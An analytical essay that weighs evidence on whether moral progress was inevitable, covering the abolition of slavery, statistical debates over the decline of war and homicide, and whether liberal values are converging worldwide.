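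Antislavery ideas also spread from Britain. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded France's antislavery society after visiting London and meeting Thomas Clarkson, the leading British campaigner. In 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade. It did so before Britain, but partly because its government expected Britain and France to act soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

MacAskill uses this history to argue that slavery could have been widespread and legal in the modern world. He points out that emancipation remained uncertain even after 1807. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years. A slave rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade members of Parliament that keeping slavery endangered the colonies. Two of the most important campaigners died between 1833 and 1838, and the historian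 Michael Taylor suggests that the cause might have stalled if it had not succeeded by then.

MacAskill's view that abolition was not inevitable is at least implicit in almost all current scholarship, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023). But "not inevitable" covers everything from a near-certainty to a fluke, and historians disagree about where abolition falls in that range. In *Moral Capital*, Brown called the British movement a historical accident that might just as easily never have occurred. He is more cautious in the interview, where he says that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century but that he is not calling its end unlikely or "highly contingent". Brown thinks that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

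David Eltis, a historian of the slave trade, sees abolition as a likely result of a general movement towards liberal ideas in northwestern Europe. Once people believed that everyone had a right not to be coerced, they had trouble denying it to slaves. MacAskill replies that people can live with an inconsistency for a long time. The United States, for example, conscripted almost two million men for the Vietnam War, and its constitution still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime.

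Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* also takes issue with a passage in which MacAskill passes over slave resistance because it is common in history and easy to explain, and turns instead to the Quakers. His method makes sense for finding out what was new in the 1780s, and so why abolition happened when it did, but a common condition can still be necessary. If slaves had never resisted, abolitionists would have had a much harder time convincing Parliament that slavery was cruel and dangerous. Leaving resistance out therefore makes abolition look more dependent on a few English reformers than it was.

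### Whether abolition needed Christianity

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace abolition to the belief that God made all human beings and that they are equal in his eyes. They suggest this belief may have spread because it led Christians to send missionaries abroad. They would like to think people could have come to oppose slavery without it, but they read history as showing that moral development was more fragile than that.

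Religion contributed to abolition in Britain. Kaufmann and Pape find that Methodists, Baptists, Quakers and other Protestants outside the established church supplied most of the movement's support. These groups held that Africans, as God's children, had reason and could be saved, and that slavery hindered their salvation. But Christians had believed in a common creator for some 1,700 years while many owned slaves, and the Church of England owned two slave plantations on Barbados, so belief in human equality before God was at most one cause of abolition.

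Kaufmann and Pape think that fear for England made believers willing to make sacrifices for abolition. Many expected God to punish the whole nation for its sins. In 1807 the lawyer James Stephen asked why his country faced war and possible revolution, and told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's wrath. Religious minorities also disliked the planters for persecuting their missionaries, and saw the planters as allies of the church and aristocracy that denied these minorities equal rights at home. Supporters' concern for slaves was therefore mixed with concern for their own souls, country and legal position. Some supporters did accept losses for the sake of strangers. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

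Brown thinks that almost every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them, and that this did not make them insincere. He also notes that they rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that most still expected them to go on working once they were free. The movement's success depended partly on benevolence, but also on ambitions and fears that had little to do with enslaved people.

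It is hard to test whether some other belief could have had the same effect as Christianity, because nearly all antislavery ideas in Europe and the Americas came from cultures with a Christian background. The evidence supports the claim that Christianity helped to bring about abolition there, but not the stronger claim that no society could have abolished slavery without it.

### Other abolitions and relapses

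Rulers elsewhere restricted slavery long before the British campaign. In China, the usurper Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 and withdrew the ban three years later. Later rulers attempted other reforms, often as part of a struggle for power, but slavery returned under new dynasties. MacAskill cites an estimate that about a third of the people in the northeastern province of Liaodong were slaves in 1626. China abolished slavery for good only in 1909. In Japan, the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi prohibited the trade in people in 1587, mainly to stop merchants from selling Japanese captives abroad. A few years later his armies invaded Korea and brought back many captives, some of whom traders sold. These cases show that people independently thought of limiting slavery, but not that they independently formed movements to end it for everyone.

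Europe's history of slavery and serfdom also gives mixed evidence. Slavery had died out in England and France by the end of the twelfth century. After the Black Death, free labour gradually replaced serfdom in western Europe, but landlords in parts of eastern Europe responded to similar pressures by tightening serfdom, probably because the balance of power between landlords and peasants was different there. Western Europeans who had stopped enslaving one another also went on to enslave Africans by the million, so they had narrowed the group of people they were willing to enslave without giving up slavery.

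Russia is a better case for Cohen. Tsar Alexander II freed more than twenty million serfs in 1861 without British naval coercion. Five years earlier he had told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. His fear of revolt fits Cohen's claim that resistance makes bondage harder to maintain. Russia had also just lost the Crimean War, which convinced many officials that the country had to modernise, so he acted for reasons of state as well as any concern he had for the serfs.

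Haiti is the clearest exception to British leadership. In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, later Haiti, began the revolt that ended slavery there. French officials in the colony proclaimed emancipation in 1793, when they needed the rebels' support, and the government in Paris extended it to other colonies in 1794. Britain sent troops to Saint-Domingue and kept slavery in force in the areas it occupied. Brown's remark that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force therefore overstates Britain's role. Chile in 1823 and Mexico in 1829 also abolished slavery before Britain freed its own colonial slaves, although slavery was a small part of their economies and their leaders shared many European ideas.

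The Haitian case also shows how easily a government could reverse abolition. Napoleon restored slavery in France's colonies in 1802, and France did not abolish it permanently until 1848. The same French law had abolished slavery in both Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue. French troops defeated the former slaves in Guadeloupe, but in Saint-Domingue the former slaves' army kept them from retaking the colony, which became independent in 1804. This difference fits Cohen's argument about resistance, but it suggests that freedom depended on military strength rather than on growing kindness among the French.

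In the twentieth century, forced labour returned in industrial countries. MacAskill reports that Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War, who made up about a quarter of its workforce at the peak. Soviet forced labour peaked in 1946 at six million people, or 8 percent of the working population. Neither government legalised the private ownership of people, so abolition could be said to have survived, though this made the prisoners no freer. It took foreign armies to end the German system. The Soviet government dismantled much of its own after Stalin died in 1953, partly because the camps were expensive and prisoners were rebelling. Cohen could count the Soviet case in his favour, but industrialisation prevented neither system.

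### Slavery under other names

Blake's other objection to Cohen is that an institution can disappear in name while much of what made it repugnant continues. After federal troops withdrew from the American South in 1877, southern states brought back many features of slavery under the racial laws known as Jim Crow. From 1901 Mississippi ran a prison farm, Parchman, where guards made convicts pick cotton under threat of whipping. The prison ended its worst practices only in the 1970s, under legal pressure.

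Estimates of slavery today depend on a similarly broad definition. In *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), the International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the human rights group Walk Free define modern slavery as exploitation that a person cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence, coercion, deception or abuse of power. They estimated that 49.6 million people were living in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour, including 3.9 million whom states forced to work, and 22 million were in forced marriages.

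The total of 49.6 million is about 9 million higher than the organisations' estimate for 2016, partly because they counted more forced marriages. It is hard to compare with figures from 1800, when officials counted people as slaves if somebody legally owned them and did not count forced wives. The total is about 0.6 percent of the world's population. By comparison, an estimated 20 percent of Ethiopians were slaves in the early 1930s. Legal abolition changed a great deal, although others can still coerce tens of millions of people.

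### Bound to happen, or happened once and spread

The claim that slavery was bound to end *eventually* is hard to refute. Suppose each century had a 3 percent chance of producing a movement strong enough to abolish slavery across the world. Given enough centuries, abolition would be almost certain. But the chance of no such movement in the two centuries after 1800 would be 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 percent, and slavery would probably still be legal today. Someone who calls abolition inevitable therefore has to give a date by which it would have happened, or at least name the conditions that would have brought it about.

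If industrialisation was the cause, countries should have abolished slavery as they industrialised, whether or not they traded with Britain or had reason to fear its navy. If abolition mainly spread from Britain, its timing should follow British treaties, warships and antislavery societies more closely than the spread of factories. Brazil's ban on importing enslaved people fits the second pattern. Russia's emancipation fits neither very well, since the country was still overwhelmingly agricultural and acted without British coercion.

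A country that abolished slavery only under pressure from a stronger one would likely be tempted to restore it once that pressure stopped. No recognised state has restored legal slavery since Britain's decline as a world power, which suggests that abolition now has support of its own, although outside pressure has never gone away because the United Nations and other international bodies also condemn slavery. The Islamic State, which rejected those bodies, openly revived slavery in 2014 for captured Yazidi women and children.

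The best evidence that abolition was inevitable would be a society that profited from slavery, had little contact with European or American abolitionists, and still developed a lasting movement to free everyone, including foreigners. Two or three such societies would support the claim more strongly than all the countries that followed Britain. Historians know of many slave societies and many slave revolts, but MacAskill can find only one global wave of abolition. The places that acted early, such as Pennsylvania in 1780, mostly drew on the Quaker and Enlightenment ideas behind that wave.

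## Whether the decline of war is a trend

War should be a better test than abolition of whether societies grow kinder. Abolition seems to have happened only once, whereas states choose between war and peace every year, and historians have counted the dead from two centuries of wars. The best-known optimist, the psychologist Steven Pinker, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined, some over millennia and others over decades.

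Pinker reported that homicide rates in European countries fell tenfold to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. For war, he estimated that violence caused about 15 percent of deaths on average at prehistoric burial sites, but about 3 percent in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that the list favoured sites already known for violence, which would inflate the average. The figures since 1945 don't depend on skeletal evidence. In a 2011 essay, Pinker and the political scientist Joshua Goldstein put the annual rate of death in war at almost 300 per 100,000 people worldwide during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century.

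Pinker proposed five causes of the decline. Governments that monopolise force punish attackers and make private revenge unnecessary. Trade makes other people more valuable alive than dead. The growing influence of women weakens cultures of male honour. Reading, travel and news help people imagine the lives of strangers. The habit of abstract reasoning leads people to treat violence as a problem to solve.

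He did not claim that these causes must prevail. In his preface, he warns that the decline is "not guaranteed to continue", which makes it a trend rather than a law. Other writers, including John Smart, cite the book as evidence that history has a direction.

### Why a few wars decide the answer

War sizes are heavy-tailed, which means a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The standard dataset, from the Correlates of War project, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. In a January 2018 post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort calculated that the median war before 1945 killed 11,808 people. The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, about 1,400 times as many.

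For wars above 7,061 deaths, the sizes closely follow a power law:

chance that a war exceeds x deaths = (7,061 / x)^0.525

A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.3 times as rare. Of the wars that pass 7,061 deaths, about one in eleven should pass 700,000. With an exponent this low, the average size of a war never stabilizes as more wars are counted, because eventually a new war kills more people than most of the earlier ones combined. So a long run of small wars is weak evidence that large ones have become less likely.

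Large wars are also rare, so long gaps between them are common. Suppose wars between great powers arrive at random, once in 50 years on average. The chance of none in 80 years is e^(−80/50), or about 20 percent. Peace since 1945 would then be mildly lucky, and it would take about 150 years without such a war to bring the chance below 5 percent. The gap still counts for something. If the true rate had dropped to one war in 200 years, the chance of an 80-year gap would be 67 percent, so the gap favours that hypothesis over the first by about three to one. (Anyone who counts the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, has to start the clock in 1953.)

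### The case for constant risk

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, began the statistical study of war in the 1940s. He hoped for peace but did not find a trend towards it. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) quotes his final conclusion that the variations in battle deaths "might be merely random".

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this idea on the 95 wars by asking whether a world with an unchanging risk of war could have produced the peaceful decades after 1945. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five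 began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

The apparent halving is largely due to the years from 1914 to 1939, when ten of the 19 earlier wars began. The other nine began over the 91 years before 1914, about one every ten years, which is not far from the postwar rate. Clauset writes that the long peace "has simply balanced the books" after an unusually violent generation.

To see what luck could do, he simulated histories in which the risk never changed:

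1. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began.
2. He gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so that any size could come up again.
3. He counted how the large wars accumulated and repeated the exercise many times.

Most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1945. Clauset then extended the simulations into the future, with new wars starting at the historical rate, and assumed that the real world would keep its postwar rate of one large war every 12.8 years. That rate would have to last another 100 to 140 years before 95 percent of the simulated histories looked more violent than the real one.

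About 52 wars begin per century in this record, and one of the 95 wars it covers was as deadly as the Second World War. If the risk is constant, this implies about a 42 percent chance of another war on that scale in any hundred years.

But Clauset showed only that the data can't rule out a constant risk. There have been too few large wars for the data to rule out much short of a dramatic change. With only 20 tosses, a coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time would pass a standard test of fairness about seven times in eight. Clauset accepts much of this. He says that his result limits how large any change can have been, and he told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer decades to detect a change.

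The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He fitted one power law to wars up to 1945 and another to wars since, and could not tell their slopes apart. He also measured how often states start conflicts relative to their opportunities, and found no steady decline over two centuries, although the rate dropped when the Cold War ended. He argues that states form international orders that keep the peace among their members but make conflict with rival orders more likely. Choi and Bowles found the same pattern of peace within the group and hostility toward outsiders in their simulated tribes.

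### Counting deaths or deaths per head

A longer record does not establish whether war is declining either. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. In the last 500 years, where the sources are better, large wars occurred at random, with no trend in their number. They also estimated that the true average death toll of a war is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the record is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

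Old death tolls are very uncertain. The worst atrocity on Pinker's list, adjusted for population, is the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for which he used a toll of 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 8 million to 36 million, with a middle estimate of 13 million, and think even that could be ten times too high. Historians also group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol conquests or the Hundred Years' War, which makes past wars look larger than they were.

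Much of the dispute is over whether to divide war deaths by population. Pinker divides each war's deaths by the world population at the time, which is the right way to measure a random person's chance of dying in a war. Cirillo and Taleb reply that this inflates old wars and produces a decline almost automatically, because the world's population has grown so much. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel repeated Clauset's test using deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. According to a summary on HumanProgress, they could then reject the hypothesis of no change, at about the usual 5 percent threshold, for post-1950 wars that killed at least 45 people per 100,000. At today's population, that rate equals about 3.7 million battle deaths.

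Neither deaths per capita nor absolute deaths is quite the right measure of kindness. A war that kills 100,000 people produces a lower per capita rate if a billion more people live elsewhere, but the government that started it is no more benevolent. Counting only absolute deaths, however, makes a village with one murder as peaceful as a city with one.

### Looking for a break

Using the same dataset, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) reached a more hopeful result in *Statistical sightings of better angels*. They looked for a change point, a moment when the distribution of war sizes shifted. Their method treats each war in turn as the last of an earlier period, fits separate distributions to the wars before and after the break, and compares how well each pair fits. The best candidate was 1950, the start of the Korean War. The date is uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*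 (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely years. The later paper uses data on how often certain words appear in print, an idea from Pinker, to try to narrow the range, but this requires assuming that word use and the distribution of war sizes changed at the same time.

The researchers also estimated how large the change was. They calculated the size that three-quarters of wars stay below, for the periods before and after the break, and found that it fell significantly. This estimate matters because the method for locating the break assumes that one exists and will return one even for a series that never changed, as *Wars and Whales* (Cunen, 2018) explains.

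In his Oslo post, Hjort had applied a version of the method to only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, and it placed the break at 1965, when the Vietnam War escalated. The estimated chance that a war in this group would reach 100 times that threshold fell from about one in eight before the break to about one in 71 afterwards. Hjort's test gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the risk had not changed. But the test assumes that 1965 was chosen in advance, whereas the method selected it because the contrast there was greatest. Two checks that did not fix the date gave weaker results. One found no statistically significant change, and the other gave a p-value of 0.06.

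The two camps can draw different conclusions from the same 95 wars for several reasons. Clauset assumes no change and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, while the Oslo researchers assume a change and estimate when it happened and how big it was. Clauset's conclusion depends on the largest wars, and only five of those began after 1939. The 2020 study used all 95, including enough medium-sized wars for a shift in them to be detectable. Clauset also dates the long peace from 1940, so it includes the Korean War, whereas a break at 1950 puts that war in the earlier, more violent period.

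The Oslo method tests for a single break. When Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of breaks and used several datasets, they found support for a change around 1950, but also for changes in the 1830s, in 1910 and in 1994. The typical war between states has probably become smaller since the middle of the twentieth century. It is still unknown whether the giant wars, which account for most of the deaths, have become less likely.

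### The record since 2003

The lists of wars that Clauset and the Oslo researchers used end in 2003 or 2007. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, covers the years since. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), states took part in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen, the most since 1992, passed 1,000 battle deaths, the program's threshold for a war.

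The table shows deaths from all organised violence, including massacres of civilians and fighting between armed groups. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria*, by Pettersson, Davies and colleagues. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues. The 2024 figure comes from WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*.

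| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76,300 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 80,100 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 310,000 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 154,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 187,000 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 3.0 |

The counts vary a little between publications. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same program's data and gives more than 255,000 deaths for 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, about 62 percent of all battle deaths. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود* reports that the program's preliminary count for January to April 2026 was nearly double that for the same months of 2025.

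Pinker never promised a smooth decline, so these figures do not refute him. The death rate has tripled since 2019 but is still about a tenth of the rate he and Goldstein gave for the Korean War. The war in Ukraine is also consistent with the postwar pattern. At a rate of one large war every 12.8 years, one or two would be expected between 2003 and 2025.

They do count against the claim that the decline is a law. Therese Pettersson, a senior analyst at the program, links the rise to a world with several centres of power, where the United States acts less clearly as a policeman and diplomats find it harder to mediate. If she is right, the earlier peace depended on political conditions that have since weakened.

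### Homicide

The evidence for a long decline in homicide in Europe is stronger than the evidence for a decline in war. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose estimates Pinker used, put the English rate at about 23 killings per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and at less than 1 in the twentieth. Rates also fell in the Netherlands, Scandinavia, Germany and Italy, though at different times.

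Homicide does not have the statistical problem that war has, because no single murder can dominate the total. A country of five million people with 20 killings per 100,000 has about 1,000 a year. Chance would typically move that number by about 30, so it could not explain a fall from 1,000 to 50 that lasted for generations.

Estimates of past homicide rates are uncertain because historians have to guess medieval populations and court records survive unevenly. Modern surgeons also save many people whose wounds would once have killed them. This explains part of the fall in deaths, but hardly all of it, since much of the decline came before doctors could do much for a stab wound. The trend has also reversed at times, as when homicide rose in much of the Western world from the 1960s and did not fall back until the 1990s.

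Pinker's main explanation comes from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that as kings gathered power, nobles had to win favour at court instead of fighting their neighbours, and that habits of self-control then spread to other classes. Eisner found that the killings that declined most were fights between men, often over honour, while killings within families fell much less. This pattern fits stronger courts and greater self-control better than growing love for other people. Over the same centuries, European states conquered much of the world, so Europeans became less dangerous to one another but not to other peoples.

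### What a real decline would reveal about values

Even if war has declined, as optimists claim, benevolence is only one possible reason, and several others require no concern for anyone else's welfare.

Nuclear deterrence is the clearest of these. A government that holds back because the enemy could destroy its cities is following the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it has no such reason to spare a country without nuclear weapons. Deterrence may also prevent many wars while creating a small chance of a much worse one. If it made great-power war ten times less likely but fifty times more deadly, expected deaths would rise fivefold even though the historical record would look more peaceful.

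Trade gives people a reason not to kill their customers, but only while the trade lasts, and even this effect is uncertain. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined an earlier study of how trade ties affect armed disputes, looking at full-scale wars instead, and found no clear effect. Because wars are so rare, the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

Two of Pinker's five causes, government and trade, can reduce violence even among entirely selfish people. States deter their subjects from killing by punishing it, though rulers can turn the same power on people they dislike. Pinker's claim that people have learned to imagine the lives of strangers concerns benevolence most directly, and there is some evidence for it. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* suggests that the protests against that war may have made it harder for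 governments to start others. Many protesters were horrified by what American bombs did to Vietnamese villagers, though many also feared for conscripts from their own country.

Battle deaths are a poor way to separate these motives, because soldiers can shoot back, which gives any army a selfish reason to avoid fighting. Killings of unarmed civilians are better evidence, since the victims have little power to retaliate. The Uppsala program counted about 76,500 deaths from this one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before and the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Most of the victims died in Sudan, many of them after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher. One massacre, even on this scale, can't establish a worldwide trend in values, and killings by drug cartels and other non-state groups fell that year to their lowest level since 2013.

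## Whether the spread of liberal values shows convergence on moral truth

Abolition and the fall in homicide are two of many changes in the same direction. Over the last few centuries governments also gave up judicial torture, women won the vote, colonial empires broke up and democracy spread. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) proposes that all these changes happened because people have been discovering moral truths, much as they discovered the age of the Earth. If he is right, the trend did not depend on Quakers or the British navy, and intelligent beings elsewhere could make the same discoveries.

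By liberalism Huemer means a broad outlook, not a party programme. Liberals in his sense treat people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. His argument has six steps:

1. Attitudes to war, torture, slavery, women, race, empire and dictatorship have all moved in a liberal direction. The change has gone on for centuries and has reached nearly every country.
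2. Genetic change is too slow to explain it. Racial segregation lost its respectability in the United States within decades, and not because racists had fewer children.
3. Random cultural drift cannot explain it either, because drift would take different societies in different directions and would not produce changes that all fit one outlook.
4. Separate explanations for each reform, such as industry making slavery unprofitable, leave it a coincidence that so many reforms came together.
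5. If liberal values are true and people have even a weak ability to recognise moral truths, societies should start with varied and mostly mistaken beliefs and slowly come to agree, as they did about astronomy and disease.
6. Discovery is therefore the best explanation of the trend.

Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery made its abolition predictable, because people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. He does not claim that injustice acts directly on matter.

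Huemer also describes how people could discover moral truths even though nearly everyone absorbs their morals from their upbringing. People differ in how biased they are, so in most generations a few notice an error that their neighbours miss. They seldom see far beyond their own culture. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought their promises were worthless. Once most people accepted Locke's view, later reformers could go further. Huemer expects such reformers to prevail because they tend to be more rational than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or politicians.

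Educated reformers can also be confidently wrong. In the early twentieth century many American professors, doctors and judges supported eugenics, and about thirty states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation. Later generations corrected the mistake, as Huemer could reply, but part of the reason was that Nazi Germany had discredited eugenics, not that the more rational side had won a debate. The other tendency he describes works slowly at best, since most Britons thought slavery wrong for decades before anyone campaigned against it.

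Peter Singer makes a similar argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Evolution gave people concern for their relatives and their group. But people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another. Since "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, they look for reasons that any member of the group could accept. Someone who has agreed that a neighbour's interests count as much as their own will find it hard to say why a foreigner's should count for less. Singer thinks the same is true of an animal's interests. He compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight, because people can't tell in advance where it will lead. However, this reasoning persuades only people who care about being consistent, and many slaveholders who praised liberty evidently did not care enough to give up slavery.

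### Whether values are converging

Laws are an imperfect guide to what people believe, since a government can abolish a custom that its people still approve of. Researchers on the World Values Survey have interviewed random samples of adults in successive waves since 1981. *Emancipating Sexuality*, one of many studies to use the results, compares between 81 and 93 societies, spread fairly evenly across the world's regions.

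The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built a theory of modernisation on these data. In their theory, as a country industrialises, its people move from "traditional" values, which centre on religion and authority, to "secular-rational" ones. Later, when most people do knowledge work instead of factory work and have grown up without fear of hunger, they move from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and personal choice. Welzel calls the values that favour individual freedom "emancipative". He expects wealth and security to encourage these values, and the values to encourage democracy.

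*Cultures and Persons* reports that emancipative values rose in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, Welzel found signs that wealth and these values promote each other. Many countries joined the survey late, and he filled some of the gaps by projecting their later rates of change backwards, which weakens the evidence for the early years.

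Countries can all move in one direction while growing further apart, so a rise almost everywhere does not establish convergence. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured how far apart countries' values were. They used 40 questions about values that interviewers had asked in all seven waves from 1981 to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. For each question they put the answers on a common scale, averaged them within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the national averages in each wave, which grows as countries move apart.

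Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread in their answers grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. In the first surveys of each country, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis chose obedience. In the latest, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

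Values have diverged mostly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and wealth alone does not explain it. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

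A defender of convergence can answer that the West is ahead on a path other countries will follow. Suppose that tolerance eventually rises from 0.1 to 0.9 everywhere, but half the world's countries start forty years before the others. The gap between the two halves will widen for decades and then close, so a survey that ends before it starts to close will show only divergence. One result fits this explanation: among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were more distinct in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move significantly further apart in the 2010s. Other results fit it badly. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, the averages for Asia and Africa hardly moved, and neighbouring countries have come to resemble each other more, which suggests that the world may be dividing into regions with different values. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey, which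 the survey dates to 2024–2026, may help distinguish between these possibilities.

Those seven questions concern sex, family and death, not slavery or conquest, so Huemer may be right about some liberal values and wrong about others. Democracy, another of his examples, has lost ground. Huemer wrote that it had reached about half the world's countries and seemed "poised to take over the globe". The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. About 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Huemer expects progress over centuries, so a generation of decline would not refute his view, but he does not say how long a reversal would have to last to count against it.

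### Explanations that do not need moral truth

Agreement on many liberal values is still much wider than it was in 1700, and this needs an explanation. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, the philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2019) offers one that does not appeal to moral truth. Like Wrangham, he thinks that early foragers got rid of domineering males, and he adds that they then set up strict equality among adult men. Farming brought hierarchy back, because large militarised societies absorbed or exterminated the egalitarian ones. Most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused, so they resist when they can. But peasants facing an army cannot overthrow their rulers as easily as two dozen foragers can overthrow a bully, so progress since the rise of farming has been slow.

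Cofnas adds a second process. As life becomes safer, people see less violence and find it more shocking, and they have less reason to fear outsiders. Both changes allow more empathy, which encourages further reform.

This history is a problem for Huemer even if it is not accepted in full. He assumes that primitive societies had badly mistaken morals and that later ones improved on them. If foragers were already egalitarian, liberal values declined and then returned, so part of what looks like moral discovery is a return to earlier values. Forager equality was limited, however. Cofnas notes that foragers were often violently aggressive towards outsiders, and their egalitarian norms did not clearly extend to women.

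Self-interest explains why people demand freedom for themselves better than it explains why they grant it to others. A majority gains by ending its own oppression, but British cutlers gained nothing by freeing Africans in Jamaica. Cofnas has to rely on empathy to explain such cases.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on concern for outsiders. In their theory, which Cofnas summarises, strangers could bring early humans disease and attack, or trade and mates. People therefore evolved a flexible psychology that excludes outsiders under threat and includes them in safer times. Huemer considered a gene of this general kind and saw no reason why selection would favour it, but the mixture of dangers and opportunities would make it useful. His other objection, that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries and yet ran the oppression, is harder to answer. Cofnas adds that men's oppression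 of women was never due to fear of them as a diseased or hostile tribe. Men had the power to ignore what women wanted, and women gained rights largely by organising.

Powerful countries have also spread their own values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, cites British pressure against the slave trade and the adoption of democratic values in Germany and Japan after their defeat in 1945. They suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Pressure can even produce sincere belief. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the United States government moved to suppress it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

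One society can influence another's values without force. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues that the historical record fits antirealism, the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths, better than it fits Huemer's view. According to Cofnas, one of Hopster's explanations is that countries that trade, exchange news and depend on one another come to share an outlook, and that this outlook is now liberal partly by accident.

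These explanations can all be partly true. They also answer Huemer's complaint about coincidence, because a single cause, such as the influence of liberal states or the resistance of oppressed people, could advance many reforms at once. They differ over where the trend should stop:

| Main cause of the trend | Where progress should stall or reverse |
|---|---|
| Discovery of moral truth | Where people cannot think and argue freely |
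| Prosperity and safety | In long periods of poverty or fear |
| Resistance by oppressed people | With victims who cannot organise |
| Power of liberal states | When illiberal states become stronger |
| Conformity | When the shared culture changes direction |

Democracy has stalled while China has grown richer and stronger. This fits the fourth row, but one generation is too short a time to distinguish the fourth row from the fifth.

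Cofnas thinks that realism and antirealism predict much the same convergence, so observing it should not change anyone's confidence in either view much, though he does not claim to have disproved realism. Suppose someone is undecided and thinks that convergence had an 80 percent chance if liberal values are objectively true and a 10 percent chance if they are not. Seeing it happen should raise their confidence in realism from 50 to 89 percent. If Cofnas persuades them that the second figure is really 60 percent, their confidence should rise only to 57 percent.

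Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, points out that a follower of Hobbes could reject Cofnas's assumption that self-interest does not lead people towards moral truth. If morality consists of the rules that self-interested people would rationally agree to live under, then people who bargain their way to liberal rules are discovering what morality requires. This would be a kind of moral truth, but it would offer little to anyone too weak to take part in the bargaining.

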